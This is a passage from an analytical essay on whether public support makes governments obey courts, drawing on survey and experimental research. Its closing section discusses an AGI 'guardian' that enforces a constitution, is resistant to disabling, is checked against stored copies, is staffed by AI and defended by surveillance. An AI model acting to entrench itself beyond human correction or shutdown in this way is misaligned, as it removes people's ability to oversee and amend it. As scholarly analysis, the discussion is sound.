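O'Donohue reports that in 2018, 83 percent of Salvadorans said it would not be justified for a president to dissolve the highest court, even in very difficult times. But when President Bukele removed the constitutional court's judges and the independent attorney general in 2021, more than 70 percent of the public supported him.

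If both surveys represent the country, more than half of Salvadorans must have rejected dissolving the court in 2018 and supported dismissing its judges in 2021. They may not all have changed their principles. Dismissing the judges leaves a court for the president to fill, so a person can accept that and still oppose dissolving the court, particularly if they think the existing judges are bad. The 2018 question was also about an unnamed president, while the president who acted in 2021 was very popular.

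In El Salvador in 2018, 83 percent of the public sided with the court on a question much like the ones Gibson uses to measure diffuse support. That support did not protect the judges once the public had to choose between them and a president it liked. El Salvador is an extreme case because few presidents are as popular as Bukele, and we cannot infer from it how often such reversals happen. But it does show that a government can remove a court's judges with most of the public behind it, even where most people had recently opposed abolishing the court.

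### Why the results differ

The studies differ in what people had to give up to side with a court. Americans could object to a government ignoring a court over a lockdown without abandoning their party or one of its defining policies. In *Executives Strike Back*, by contrast, the ruling had harmed the respondent's own party, and in the deportation poll, obeying the judge meant stopping one of Trump's most popular policies. People may value obedience to courts in every case but be willing to give up only a little for it.

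Research on democracy more generally supports this. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) asked a representative sample of Americans to choose between candidates, some of whom had taken positions that violated democratic principles. FES, a German political foundation, later worked with Svolik on a similar experiment in seven European countries. It describes the American result as evidence that polarization stops voters from correcting politicians, because people in a strongly divided society concentrate on helping their own side win.

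The policy's importance cannot explain everything, because partisanship also affects how people react to minor offenses. Driscoll and her co-authors asked people in the same four countries as the lockdown experiment how to punish members of the elite who had broken a town's mask-wearing rule, and found evidence of partisan bias in the answers. No court had ruled against the offenders in that experiment, so a ruling from a trusted court may reduce the bias by settling whether somebody has broken the law. Nobody has shown this by comparing the same offense with and without a ruling.

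People also differ in what they want to protect. In an experiment in Germany and Poland, *Democracy I Like* found that citizens defend the institutions they consider important for democracy, whether or not political theorists would agree. This fits the American finding that only the third of people most loyal to the Court clearly punish attacks on it. These findings also suggest that average support for a court is less informative than how many people care strongly about it and how many of them currently vote for the government.

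Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 52 out of every 100 voters support a president. Twelve of those supporters are firmly loyal to the court, and a quarter of them would switch to the opposition if the president defied it. The president would then lose 3 votes and be defeated with 49. A president who started with 60 and lost the same 3 votes would still win with 57. If defying the court also attracted 2 new voters who disliked the ruling, the first president would finish with 51 and win. The same loyalty to a court can therefore restrain one president but not another, and a few voters can decide the outcome.

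### From survey answers to votes

Survey experiments tell every respondent what the politician did, but outside an experiment many people never find out. In Marquette's July 2026 survey, 37 percent of adults had heard nothing about a major Supreme Court ruling from June that let presidents remove the heads of independent agencies. Even more people would miss it if officials quietly failed to carry out a ruling. The experiments therefore estimate *C*, the support an official would lose if everyone knew, but not *p*, the chance that people notice.

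Experiments also assume that somebody has taken the government to court and won. Nelson points out that this takes money and time. If a government closes an aid agency and a court reverses the decision months later, the ruling comes too late for people who missed their medication in the meantime. Voters may also have lost interest by then.

Driscoll and Nelson think their estimates may be too high for another reason. People tend to react more strongly to a short description in a survey than to the same information among everything else they hear during a campaign. But people who are very loyal to the Supreme Court tend to know more about politics, and people who know more are more likely to vote. The loyal third may therefore make up more than a third of voters, which would make the penalty in a real election larger than the average among all adults.

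Few studies use real votes, which can settle some of this. Graham and Svolik combined their survey with a study of the 2017 special election for Montana's US House seat, but that study concerned democratic principles in general rather than a politician who had defied a court. In Poland, where a survey found that court rulings made no difference, voters later brought the opposition to power. A government that has weakened the courts can lose an election even if no court ruling turns voters against it, and it can be hard to tell how much the courts had to do with the result.

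Elections held after a politician has defied a court would not settle the matter either. Officials who expect defiance to lose them many votes will usually obey the court, so those who openly defy it tend to have the least to fear from voters. Their re-election does not show that a less popular official could also have defied the court and won.

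## Does support for a court survive rulings people dislike?

The voters who clearly punish politicians for attacking a court are its most loyal supporters, so the court needs them to stay loyal even when it rules against a government they voted for. For decades, most American researchers thought unpopular rulings did little lasting damage to a court's support. They attributed this largely to positivity bias, the tendency of people who respect a court to view its actions favorably.

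### Loyalty or agreement

In 2013 the political scientists Brandon Bartels and Christopher Johnston challenged this view in *On the Ideological Foundations of Supreme Court Legitimacy in the American Public*. Their theory, as summarized in *Supremely Polarizing* (Davis and Hitt, 2026), is that people judge how far the Court's rulings are from their own ideology and revise their trust in the Court accordingly. A liberal who sees one conservative ruling after another would become less pleased with the Court's work and also less willing to defend its powers. If the theory is right, much of what Gibson calls legitimacy is agreement with the Court.

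In *Is the U.S. Supreme Court's Legitimacy Grounded in Performance Satisfaction and Ideology?* (2015), Gibson and Nelson disputed how Bartels and Johnston had measured disagreement and argued that its effect on loyalty to the Court is small.

Disagreement with a court is hard to measure. Researchers can ask people how liberal or conservative they and the Court are, and take the difference. But someone who dislikes the Court for another reason, such as a scandal over a justice's gifts, may describe it as further from their own views than it is. Researchers can also ask about particular rulings, but many people have never heard of them. General questions about the Court avoid that problem but may measure loyalty as well as satisfaction.

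As in Fletcher and Howe's Canadian survey, the results depend heavily on the questions asked. In Gibson's February 2023 survey, ideological closeness to the Court had a correlation of only .13 with loyalty, so it accounts for about 2 percent (the correlation squared) of the differences in loyalty between people. Davis and Hitt used a broader measure in a 2024 survey of 1,000 people. They asked whether people approved of the Court, whether it ignored what ordinary people think, and whether it made them scared for the future of democracy. This measure had a correlation of .64 with loyalty, so it accounts for about 41 percent of the differences.

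Davis and Hitt argue that people can be unhappy with the Court without knowing its rulings, which is a good reason to ask broader questions. But one of their questions resembles those that measure loyalty, though they maintain that none do. Someone who thinks the Court ignores ordinary people will probably also agree with one of Gibson's loyalty statements, that the Court should be less independent so that it listens to them more. When Davis and Hitt instead combined approval with a question about whether the Court does what is best for the country, they found no statistically significant link to loyalty. The .64 is therefore probably too high, and the .13 covers only one of the reasons people may be dissatisfied.

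### The abortion ruling

*Dobbs*, the abortion ruling of June 2022, has been the hardest test of whether people keep supporting a court after a ruling they dislike, because most people heard about it and many have moral convictions about abortion that they do not have about issues such as tariffs.

Gibson counted the people who did not give a supportive answer to any of his three loyalty questions. They made up 31.5 percent of Americans in July 2020, 31.4 percent that December, 25.5 percent in March 2021 and 45 percent in July 2022, just after the *Dobbs* ruling. Gibson had long argued that the Court's legitimacy was resilient, but he concluded in *Losing Legitimacy* that *Dobbs* had made a sizable and perhaps unprecedented dent in it. He thought the Court might be at greater risk than at any time since Roosevelt's attack on it in the 1930s.

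The timing suggests that the ruling reduced support for the court more than the appointments that made it possible. The Senate confirmed Justice Amy Coney Barrett in October 2020, which gave conservatives a 6–3 majority, but the share of people with no supportive answers was almost the same that December as it had been in July. However, sixteen months passed between the March 2021 and July 2022 surveys, so other events may have contributed to the drop.

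Gibson repeated the survey in February 2023 to see whether the damage had lasted. This time, 40.7 percent of respondents gave no supportive answers. Average loyalty was not measurably different from July 2022 and was clearly lower than in July 2020, so the loss had lasted at least six months.

By 2023, loyalty to the Court had less to do with what people thought of *Dobbs*. In Gibson's analysis, people's views of the ruling, abortion and the Court's ideology, along with their party and background, accounted for 40 percent of the differences in loyalty in 2022 but 26 percent in 2023. Gibson suggests that a ruling gradually becomes part of someone's general opinion of a court, and that they may keep the lower opinion after forgetting what caused it, so the drop doesn't mean that people had forgiven the Court.

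He also looked for signs that democratic values were restoring loyalty, as the theory of value-based regeneration predicts. Adding three measures of these values to his 2023 analysis increased the share of differences in loyalty it explained from 26 to 44 percent. Support for the rule of law mattered most, with loyalty rising by .34 on the 0-to-1 index from the lowest level of support to the highest. In a 2020 survey, adding similar measures had increased the share explained by only 10 percentage points, so the link between values and loyalty was at least as strong after *Dobbs* as before.

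But a strong link between democratic values and loyalty does not show that loyalty has recovered. If *Dobbs* had lowered everyone's loyalty by .1, people with stronger democratic values would still be more loyal than others, and the correlation would be the same. Gibson also had no measure of values from July 2022, so he could not tell whether the link had weakened and then recovered. He acknowledges that his evidence does not settle the question, partly because he surveyed different people each time.

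Davis and Hitt followed the same people from May 2022, just after the draft opinion leaked, to April 2024. Democrats' loyalty fell by .07 between May and June 2022, while Republicans' did not change measurably. Over the whole period, 632 of 778 Democrats and 375 of 476 Republicans became less loyal. Davis and Hitt report these shares as 77 and 74 percent, but their counts imply about 81 and 79 percent. Many of the changes were small, but random variation in people's answers would have produced about as many increases as decreases.

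Neither side of the debate easily explains the decline among Republicans. If loyalty depends on ideological agreement, *Dobbs* and the conservative rulings that followed should have made Republicans more loyal. Positivity theory also predicts that people become more loyal when a court pleases them. Davis and Hitt call the result curious but do not explain it. Criticism of the Court, including reports of ethical lapses by justices, may have reached Republicans too.

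### Why experiments find less damage

Gibson's experiments are more reassuring for courts. *Devolving Dobbs* (2025) reports fifty of them, one in each state, with representative samples from late 2023. They tested how an abortion-rights ruling by a state's highest court would affect attitudes toward that court, whether or not people liked the ruling. The rulings changed specific support but not diffuse support.

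In another experiment, Gibson found (*The U.S. Supreme Court's Legitimacy*, 2024) that people usually change their evaluation of a court's performance first. The new evaluation can then undermine their loyalty to the court, but perhaps only in extraordinary circumstances. Gibson thinks *Dobbs* was one such case.

Davis and Hitt do not think experiments like these can show that loyalty is safe, because nobody should expect one unwelcome ruling in a survey to destroy a long-standing attachment. They point out that Easton never claimed specific and diffuse support were independent. He thought continued discontent could wear away even strong loyalty, and a sudden disappointment could occasionally make it collapse.

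An experiment could easily miss a gradual loss of loyalty. Suppose each unwelcome ruling lowers a person's loyalty by .01. Individual scores in Gibson's 2023 survey had a standard deviation of .24, so an experiment with 500 people in each of two groups would have a margin of error of about .03, three times the effect. But ten such rulings would lower loyalty by .1 if nothing restored it in between. Pooling fifty experiments would make a small effect easier to detect, but each experiment still measured the immediate reaction to a single decision.

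Experiments also leave out much of what follows a real ruling. After *Dobbs*, people heard months of argument from politicians, journalists and friends, much of it about whether the justices were acting as partisans. The experiments are still consistent with the surveys, because most rulings may do little harm to a court's legitimacy while a few, or a long series of defeats for the same people, do great harm.

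### When the same party keeps losing

Davis and Hitt think one party in the United States has suffered a long series of defeats. They combined surveys from 2012 to 2024 that asked the same six loyalty questions. Democrats and Republicans differed little until 2016. By September 2020, Democrats scored .11 lower than Republicans on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap then widened. In late 2024, Republicans were about as loyal as they had been in the early 2010s, while Democrats were much less loyal.

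Davis and Hitt attribute this partly to changes in the Court itself. Justices' votes used to be only weakly related to the party of the president who appointed them. For example, the Republican president George H. W. Bush appointed David Souter, who proved far more moderate than conservatives had hoped. Appointees of the two parties no longer overlap ideologically, and the Court has decided several prominent cases along party lines.

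This could outweigh even a strong positivity bias. Suppose, as before, that a ruling someone likes adds two points to their support and one they dislike subtracts one point. A person who likes three in four rulings gains an average of 1.25 points per ruling, while a person who likes only one in four loses an average of 0.25. Support can therefore rise in most groups if they take turns losing, but if the same people nearly always lose, their support falls while everyone else's rises.

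Gibson found a smaller role for party. In both 2022 and 2023, it had no separate connection with loyalty once he accounted for people's other views, including their opinion of *Dobbs*. Davis and Hitt reply that party shapes those other views. If being a Democrat makes someone more cynical about judges, and cynicism makes them less loyal, comparing only equally cynical people will hide much of the effect of party. They estimate that almost three-quarters of the gap in loyalty between the parties arises indirectly in this way. The whole gap, including the indirect part, matters for predicting which voters will defend a court.

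But their questions may make the gap look larger. Two of the six statements are complaints that the Court gets mixed up in politics, and Democrats may agree with these because they dislike the Court's recent work. Gibson's three questions don't include these statements, which may help explain why he found almost no link between party and loyalty in 2020.

Davis and Hitt also doubt that belief in the rule of law will restore the losing side's support for a court. In a 2022 experiment with 4,075 people, they described a Supreme Court ruling that either allowed or blocked the closure of polling places, and varied which party benefited. People who strongly supported the rule of law were more willing than others to accept a ruling that helped their own party, even when it made voting harder, but no more willing to accept one that helped the other party. If democratic values do restore loyalty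 to a court, they may do so mainly among people whose side wins.

### What approval ratings show

News reports about the Court's standing usually rely on approval ratings, which pollsters publish far more often than measures of loyalty. The Marquette Law School poll asks people whether they approve of the way the Court is handling its job, and Conway reports the results up to September 2026:

| Date of survey | All adults | Republicans | Independents | Democrats |
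|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 54% | 79% | 45% | 31% |
| September 2025 | 50% | 81% | 43% | 19% |
| April 2026 | 42% | 70% | 29% | 19% |
| July 2026 (published in August) | 47% | 74% | 35% | 22% |
| September 2026 | 43% | 71% | 36% | 19% |

The 12-point fall between March 2025 and April 2026 is too large to be chance. The smaller changes since then could be mostly noise, because each survey has a margin of error of just over 3 points.

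Other pollsters get quite different levels of support. Jones (2026), in *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low*, reports that only 33 percent approved of the Court in a July 2026 Gallup poll, when Marquette's figure was 47 percent. Leaving out people who gave no opinion would raise Gallup's figure by only about 2 points. In the same month, Van Green (2026), in *Favorable views of Supreme Court remain near historic low*, reported that about half of Americans viewed the Court favorably. It is therefore safer to follow one pollster over time than to compare figures from different pollsters.

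An approval rating measures specific support, so a drop in it does not by itself show that the Court has lost legitimacy. After the Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, 76 percent of Democrats but only 18 percent of Republicans approved of its work, according to The Washington Times (2022). That 58-point gap is larger than the one Marquette found in September 2026. Yet Davis and Hitt found only a small difference in loyalty between the parties in July 2015, with Republicans nearly as willing as Democrats to leave the Court's powers alone.

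Democrats' disapproval may be more dangerous for the Court because it has lasted longer and their loyalty has fallen with it. Davis and Hitt's surveys show this fall in loyalty, which approval ratings alone could not. The surveys end in 2024, so they don't show whether the fall in approval since March 2025 has reduced loyalty further.

People can disapprove of a court even when they like many of its rulings, so a court that has lost their trust may not regain it with a few popular decisions. Marquette asked about thirteen decisions from the term that ended in the summer of 2026, and a majority of the public favored eleven of them. At least 85 percent of Democrats favored the rulings on tariffs, birthright citizenship and late-arriving ballots, but only 22 percent of them approved of the Court. They may give more weight to the rulings they dislike, or still be judging the Court by *Dobbs*.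 About three-quarters of them also thought the Court often ruled in President Trump's favor.

### Which voters a court can count on

Loyalty to a court restrains a president only if some of the loyal people would otherwise vote for him. If they all oppose him already, he loses none of their votes by defying the court.

The president's supporters can also lose their loyalty to the court when it rules against him. Suppose 20 of every 100 voters support him and are loyal to the court, and half of these would desert him if he defied it. He would then lose 10 votes by defying a ruling. If the ruling itself ended the loyalty of 16 of the 20, he would lose only 2, and surveys taken before the ruling would have greatly overstated how well public support protects the court.

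The Supreme Court's public support now comes largely from supporters of the president it may have to restrain. In July 2026, 82 percent of Republicans who approved of Trump also approved of the Court, compared with 43 percent of Republicans who disapproved of him. In principle this helps the Court, because these are voters Trump could lose. Their approval also may not depend on his winning every case, since Marquette found that 74 percent of Republicans approved of the Court whether they thought it ruled for him often or rarely.

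Gallup's results are less encouraging. Republican approval of the Court fell from 79 percent in September 2025 to 58 percent in July 2026, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court public approval rating hits all-time low*. Between those dates, the Court ruled against Trump on tariffs and birthright citizenship. Marquette's surveys show a smaller fall over roughly the same period, from 81 to 74 percent. Both polls measure approval rather than loyalty, so Republicans may still be as loyal to the Court as before. They largely stayed loyal in 2015, when they were angry about a ruling on marriage, but they did not then have to choose between the Court and a president of their own party.

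Some of the Court's critics might still object if a president defied it. In April 2025, Davis and Hitt asked people about seven actions by the Trump administration, including ignoring court orders to restore funding. People who opposed these actions tended to be less satisfied with the Supreme Court, and therefore less loyal to it. But they may have been dissatisfied because they wanted the Court to restrain the president, and if so, they would be unlikely to want him to ignore its rulings. Surveys of loyalty to the Court could therefore understate opposition to defiance. However, Democrats objected to these actions more than Republicans did, so much of the extra opposition would come from people who were not going to vote for Trump's party anyway.

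The Court may have less protection against a future Democratic president. Republicans would probably be furious if that president defied it, but few of them would have voted for a Democrat anyway. The president would have to worry about losing Democratic voters, whose loyalty to the Court has fallen most.

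## Does publicity strengthen or weaken a court?

Publicity can help a court with many loyal supporters, because voters can punish the government only for disobedience they hear about. Courts can attract publicity by holding public hearings, briefing journalists, setting deadlines and checking whether officials have met them. But some of the people who start paying attention may side with the government.

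### Hearings at the German court

Judges do most of their work in private, and a public hearing gives journalists something to report. Krehbiel found that 27 of 40 high courts around the world have wide discretion over whether to hold hearings in constitutional cases. These courts can save their hearings for cases where they want an audience. Hearings at Germany's constitutional court usually take at least a full day, and the court held them in only 18 percent of the cases where it had a choice.

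Krehbiel adds hearings to Vanberg's game between court and government. In Krehbiel's version, officials caught disobeying a ruling lose both the policy, worth B to them, and votes, worth C, so they obey once the chance of being caught, p, exceeds B/(B + C).

Suppose B is 4 and C is 6, so that officials obey if p is above 0.4. The court gains 6 if a ruling against them takes effect and loses 4 if they get away with evading it. Without a hearing, p is 0.3, so officials would evade the ruling. The court would lose 1 on average by striking down the law (0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 4), so it upholds the law. If a hearing raises p to 0.5, officials would comply, and the court strikes down the law as long as it loses less than 6 by holding the hearing. If the hearing raises p only to 0.35, the court still upholds the law.

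To find out whether hearings attract attention, Krehbiel counted press articles about 231 cases decided between 2000 and 2013. Decisions that followed a hearing received about 90 percent more coverage than others. Because the court might hold hearings in cases that already interest journalists, Krehbiel also compared coverage from before any hearing was announced and found no statistically significant difference. But the average case had only 0.27 articles at that stage, so this check is weak. Cases that later got a hearing had an estimated 2.4 times as many early articles as the rest, though with numbers this small the gap could be due to chance. Some of the 90 percent may reflect interest that existed before the hearing.

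Krehbiel then examined when the court holds hearings, using 613 cases from 1983 to 2013. Governments rarely threaten to disobey, so Krehbiel treated a government's decision to file a brief defending its law as a sign that it cared enough to resist. The estimated chance of a hearing was 17 percent when the government had filed a brief and 6 percent when it had not. When governments defended their laws, hearings were also more likely on subjects the public can follow easily, such as family law and asylum (25 percent), than on technical ones such as taxes and budgets (12 percent). In these cases, the odds of the court striking down the law were about two and a half times as high if it had held a hearing.

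This behavior fits a court that seeks public attention when it expects resistance and thinks the public will understand the dispute. But judges may also want a hearing because they already doubt the law, and Krehbiel treats the hearing and the ruling as practically a single decision. The study measures what the court did, not whether governments obeyed more often after a hearing.

The court may use the electoral calendar in a similar way. Krehbiel found signs that its decisions get more press coverage in the months before a national election. The court was also more likely to strike down laws in those months, but only when it faced possible disobedience and the election came at the end of a normal term, so judges could anticipate it.

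### Press releases and rulings from below

Mexico's Supreme Court has tried to attract attention more directly. Staton studied its public relations work, including the press releases that summarize some of its rulings for the national media. *When Judges Go Public* sets out to explain both how the court decided constitutional cases and which decisions it promoted. Staton reasons that judges who depend on public support should care what citizens hear about them, especially when they overturn the policies of elected officials. It makes sense to study the two choices together because judges might rule more boldly if they know they can publicize the result. According to Krehbiel, Staton showed that public attention depends partly on what the court does.

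A court may have little control over the result, however. Engst and colleagues found that the German court is less likely to issue a press release when a decision is already easy to read, which suggests that it uses press releases to explain difficult rulings. They also found that newspapers were less likely to cover a decision when its press release was more readable, the opposite of what the researchers expected. This may be because the most readable releases described the least newsworthy cases.

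Lower courts can also alert the public before a high court has to commit itself. Strayhorn (2023), in *Lower Courts in Interbranch Conflict*, notes that the US Supreme Court was agreeing with a lower court in about 53 percent of the cases in which it overturned a federal law. In Strayhorn's model, a lower court's ruling sometimes gets the public's attention, and the government then does not dare to retaliate. The high court can then let the ruling stand without risk.

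If the public hasn't noticed a lower court's ruling, the high court can strike down the law only by risking that its own ruling will go unnoticed too. Suppose an unnoticed ruling would bring retaliation that does the high court 2 units of harm. If its ruling has a 50 percent chance of alerting the public, the court should strike down a law only when the benefit of removing it is at least 2 units. If the chance is 80 percent, that threshold falls to 0.5. The public reaction to a lower court's ruling gives the high court information it could otherwise get only by taking the risk. Strayhorn's argument is theoretical, and it assumes that an alert public always takes the courts' side.

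### Deadlines and monitoring

People also need to know when officials should have acted. The German court can declare a law void immediately, or declare it incompatible with the constitution and give the legislature time to replace it. The court sometimes sets a deadline for this but can also leave the timing open.

Krehbiel describes a case in which officials had room to delay. In 1980 the court ruled that the tax treatment of civil servants' pensions violated the constitution's guarantee of equality. The government set up a committee to design a new policy and said that the subject was complicated. About twelve years later there was still no new law, and civil servants complained to the court again. The court dismissed their complaint because it found the delay not unreasonable. If the government had missed a fixed deadline, the court would have found it harder to excuse the delay, and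 journalists could have reported the missed deadline.

A deadline works better if someone checks whether officials have met it. Costa Rica's constitutional chamber, part of its Supreme Court, began monitoring compliance with its orders and announced this at a press conference. In *A Public Strategy for Compliance Monitoring*, Gauri, Staton and Vargas Cullell compared orders issued just before the announcement with those issued just after. Officials carried out the later orders roughly two months sooner.

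The study is valuable partly because it covers ordinary claims against the state, such as requests for basic services. Most research on compliance looks at famous political disputes, but many courts spend most of their time on these ordinary claims, which few people outside the case would normally hear about. If publicity affects compliance with even these orders, a court can benefit from it without front-page coverage of each case.

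Orders issued a short time apart should be fairly similar, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of cases with and without hearings. But the evidence comes from one press conference, and anything else that changed around the same time could have contributed. If officials also hurried to carry out older orders, the comparison would understate the effect.

It is less clear whom the officials were worried about. From the announcement, they learned that the court was checking and that the public might hear the results. They may have feared voters, but an agency manager might care more about being embarrassed in front of superiors or judges, as Parrillo found among American officials. The court's reputation may have mattered too, since officials might disregard the same announcement from a court they were used to ignoring. According to *Costa Rica* (2017), a chapter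 on how officials respond to social rights rulings, the chamber is widely recognized as one of the most powerful and assertive courts in the Americas.

### When the public sides with the government

The German evidence also comes from a court that people trust. In a 2011 survey reported by Krehbiel, 80 percent of Germans said they trusted the constitutional court and 16 percent said they trusted political parties. In modeling hearings, Krehbiel assumes that the public always punishes a government it catches disobeying, so publicity in the model can only make officials more obedient.

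In *Public Awareness and the Behavior of Unpopular Courts*, Krehbiel (2021) drops the assumption that courts have strong public support. If a court lacks that support, a government can win votes by defying it, so public awareness makes the court weaker rather than stronger. This can happen even when other institutions would punish the government for its defiance.

If 8 of every 100 voters would leave a government for disobeying a popular court and 3 would join it, the government's net loss, C, is 5 voters per 100, and publicity makes disobedience more damaging to it.

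Now suppose the court is unpopular, so that 3 voters would leave and 8 would join. C is then −5, and the government gains from being noticed. Suppose also that other institutions would certainly impose a penalty worth 5:

| Chance the public notices | Value of the policy | Expected gain in votes | Penalty from other institutions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Loses 2 by disobeying, so obeys |
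| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 5 | Gains 1 by disobeying, so disobeys |

In this example, the government complies with the unpopular court while the ruling stays obscure, but defies it once p passes 0.6. A public hearing or press release could therefore cause the defiance the court wanted to prevent.

Krehbiel tested the argument on rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union, which decides disputes over EU law, and found support for the model's predictions. Krehbiel had named this court, in the earlier work on hearings, among those that have struggled to win the public's trust. Like most of the German research, the test shows how judges behave but doesn't measure how many voters would reward a government for resisting.

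Harsch, Maksimov and Wheeler argue that when European courts defy governments, their judgments tend to align with public opinion. Courts may be avoiding conflicts in which the public would side with the government, or judges may share many of the public's views. If courts are avoiding such conflicts, looking only at the rulings they make will overstate how much publicity would help them in the cases they avoid.

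A court's national popularity does not determine whether publicity helps or hurts it in a particular dispute. In 1993, two years before the crucifix ruling, 73 percent of Germans trusted the constitutional court. But many of the Bavarian premier's voters opposed the ruling, so extra publicity gave him more chances to be seen defending their crosses. Such voters' opinion of a ruling may matter more than their opinion of the court.

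### Vague on purpose

A court that expects defiance can also make that defiance harder to see by writing a vague ruling. In *The Value of Vagueness*, Staton and Vanberg (2008) ask why judges keep writing vague rulings when research has long shown that officials are less likely to carry them out than clear ones.

One reason judges write vague rulings is that they may know what result they want without knowing which policy will produce it, so they leave the details to officials who know more. Legislatures do the same when they write a broad statute and let an agency fill it in. The other reason is that vagueness hides likely defiance from the public, which keeps the court from looking powerless.

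Vague rulings protect judges from visible defiance, but they also give up one of the main ways judges put pressure on officials. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a court gains 5 when officials carry out a clear ruling and loses 6 when they visibly defy it. A vague ruling has a 30 percent chance of producing the result the court wants, also worth 5, and otherwise fails unnoticed at no loss. Its average value is therefore 1.5, and a clear ruling is worth more only if the chance of obedience is above about 68 percent. A court that expects a 60 percent chance of obedience should write vaguely, even though this halves its chance of getting what it wants. This calculation is much simpler than Staton and Vanberg's model, but it shows how judges can knowingly choose the ruling that is less likely to work.

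The best-known example is the US Supreme Court's instruction to desegregate schools "with all deliberate speed". Lanius, in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, presumes that the Court chose the phrase because it was vague. The philosopher Roy Sorensen, whom Lanius disputes, argues that most supposed advantages of vagueness come from generality. An order to desegregate at any time within ten years would be general but not vague. It would let officials choose among many schedules, but it could not hide their disobedience as a vague order can, because everyone would know if they missed the deadline.

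Courts can use this distinction to give officials some freedom while keeping disobedience visible. A German ruling, for example, can set a clear date for a new law but leave much of its content to parliament. That freedom can also lead to weak rules, as it did when the EPA set lax limits on radioactive air pollution.

Detailed instructions can also provoke officials who might have accepted a looser ruling. *Backlash and discretion* argues that lawmakers may retaliate against the court when narrow instructions restrict their freedom to make policy, but that looser instructions let them adopt policies that go against the spirit of the ruling. *Courts, Constraints, and Public Opinion in Europe* argues that a court manages this dilemma by ruling against a government when the law favors doing so, but giving it more flexibility in how it complies when the threat of disobedience is high. This lets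 the court keep its case law consistent, which may also help it keep the public's trust.

### Knowing whom to blame

Politicians may lose no votes over even a clear breach of a clear order if people can't tell who was responsible. The German pension delay lasted through several elections, and each government could cite the committee in its defense. Responsibility is easier to identify when a court orders a service for one person, because the order usually binds a particular agency. If that agency misses the deadline, a court that monitors compliance can name the agency.

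An identifiable victim may also help. When governments defended their laws, the German court had an estimated 24 percent chance of holding a hearing if an individual had brought the complaint, and an 11 percent chance in other cases. Krehbiel reasons that people relate more easily to a citizen's complaint than to a technical question referred by another court.

Naming the agency may also avoid a risk of publishing overall figures. If a court announces that officials have ignored 60 percent of its orders, citizens may be outraged, but both they and officials could also conclude that disobedience is normal. If officials obey partly because others do, as Parrillo thought, an agency that learns most others ignore orders has less reason to comply. The Costa Rican announcement avoided this problem to the extent that officials heard mainly that the court was watching them, and not that their colleagues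 were disobeying without consequence. A court that reports which agency has failed to carry out which order makes that agency look like an exception, at least if most others comply.

Publicity is most likely to help a court when an official needs the support of voters who trust the court, the order is clear enough for them to recognize a breach, and they know whom to blame. Trust largely determines whether those voters side with the court or the official, while a clear order and knowing who is responsible make their reaction stronger. If they distrust the court, the same knowledge makes it easier for them to reward the official for defying it.

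## Would an AI guardian need public support?

A self-executing guardian would still depend on people to build it and, for at least some time afterwards, not to dismantle it. It would not need officials to carry out its rulings, so it might have less use for voters who punish disobedience.

### When disobedience stops working

In the simplified version of Vanberg's model, officials disobey a court when the value of their policy, B, is greater than the support they expect to lose, p × C. This takes for granted that disobedience works, since a government that ignores a court usually keeps its policy. If disobedience might fail, officials gain from it only when

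s × B > p × C

where s is the chance that they get their way. Against a court, s is close to 1. Against a guardian that controls the machinery of government, it could be close to 0. If a policy is worth 4 and one attempt in a hundred succeeds, trying is worth only 0.04 on average. An expected loss of 0.05 would deter officials, and if they tried anyway they would nearly always fail. The right-hand side of the condition, which contains everything the public contributes, then hardly matters.

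Public opinion could still matter if defying the guardian wins votes. C is then negative, and a leader gains from trying even when the attempt is bound to fail. A president could order customs to collect a forbidden tariff, wait for the system to block the order, and then campaign against the guardian. The court-baiting that O'Donohue describes could work just as well against an AI guardian.

Officials could also try to disable the guardian itself. Success would save every policy it would have blocked, whereas evading a ruling saves only one. If it would have blocked ten policies, each worth 4 to officials, disabling it is worth 40. An attempt with a 50 percent chance of success is then worth 20 on average, so officials will hold back only if they expect to lose more than 20 in public support. If the chance is 1 percent, an expected loss of just over 0.4 is enough to deter them. This calculation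 leaves out anything the guardian does that the government likes, which Whittington would count as a reason to keep it.

Anyone who thinks a guardian could manage without the public therefore has to show that attacks on it would almost never succeed.

### A constitution with its own staff

The most detailed argument for this is Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). It assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. The philosopher William MacAskill gives a shorter version in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*. In this scenario, decision-makers agree on a constitution and build an AGI that understands it and aims to enforce it. They give the AGI the power to do so and store copies of it in several places. As the AIs doing the daily work learn and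 change, the institution reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and letting them settle what the US Constitution means.

A written constitution records only a little of what the founders thought, so judges have to work out how it applies to things the founders never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues think an AGI could preserve much more of the founders' thinking. It could discuss borderline cases with them at length, then answer questions about new cases long after they had died.

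Copying protects this knowledge from accidents. If each copy of a piece of data has a separate 1 percent chance of damage, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001 percent. These figures hold only if damage to one copy does not make damage to the others more likely. Finnveden and colleagues say that wiping out every copy would take a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action. A guardian would have to fear deliberate action by a hostile government.

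A guardian also has to learn about the world, and learning might change its values. Suppose it must decide whether a new kind of brain scan counts as a search of a person. The institution could start several fresh copies of the original guardian, explain the scans to each in a different way, and let them compare their conclusions. If they could not agree, it could choose an option that was clearly not disastrous, even if it was not the best. A more cautious institution could keep its systems away from any argument that caused such disagreement. This would make the guardian very stable, but it would tie the constitution to what the founders would have thought, so people who had come to see the matter differently would need an amendment.

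The last step is to replace the institution's staff with AI. Finnveden and colleagues point out that many governments have fallen because soldiers or security forces joined a coup or stood aside. AI workers that shared the institution's goals would not join a coup or stand aside during one, and nobody else could do the institution much harm by refusing to work. The Israeli reservists who threatened not to serve would not have had that leverage over an automated army.

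People could still actively attack the institution, and the proposed defense is surveillance. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power similar to or greater than that of a human brain. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. Computing prices have historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, which would bring the yearly cost down to between $300 and $15,000 after ten years. They think that much less surveillance would probably be enough, mainly to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival military power. They also think the population could probably still change the system by voting.

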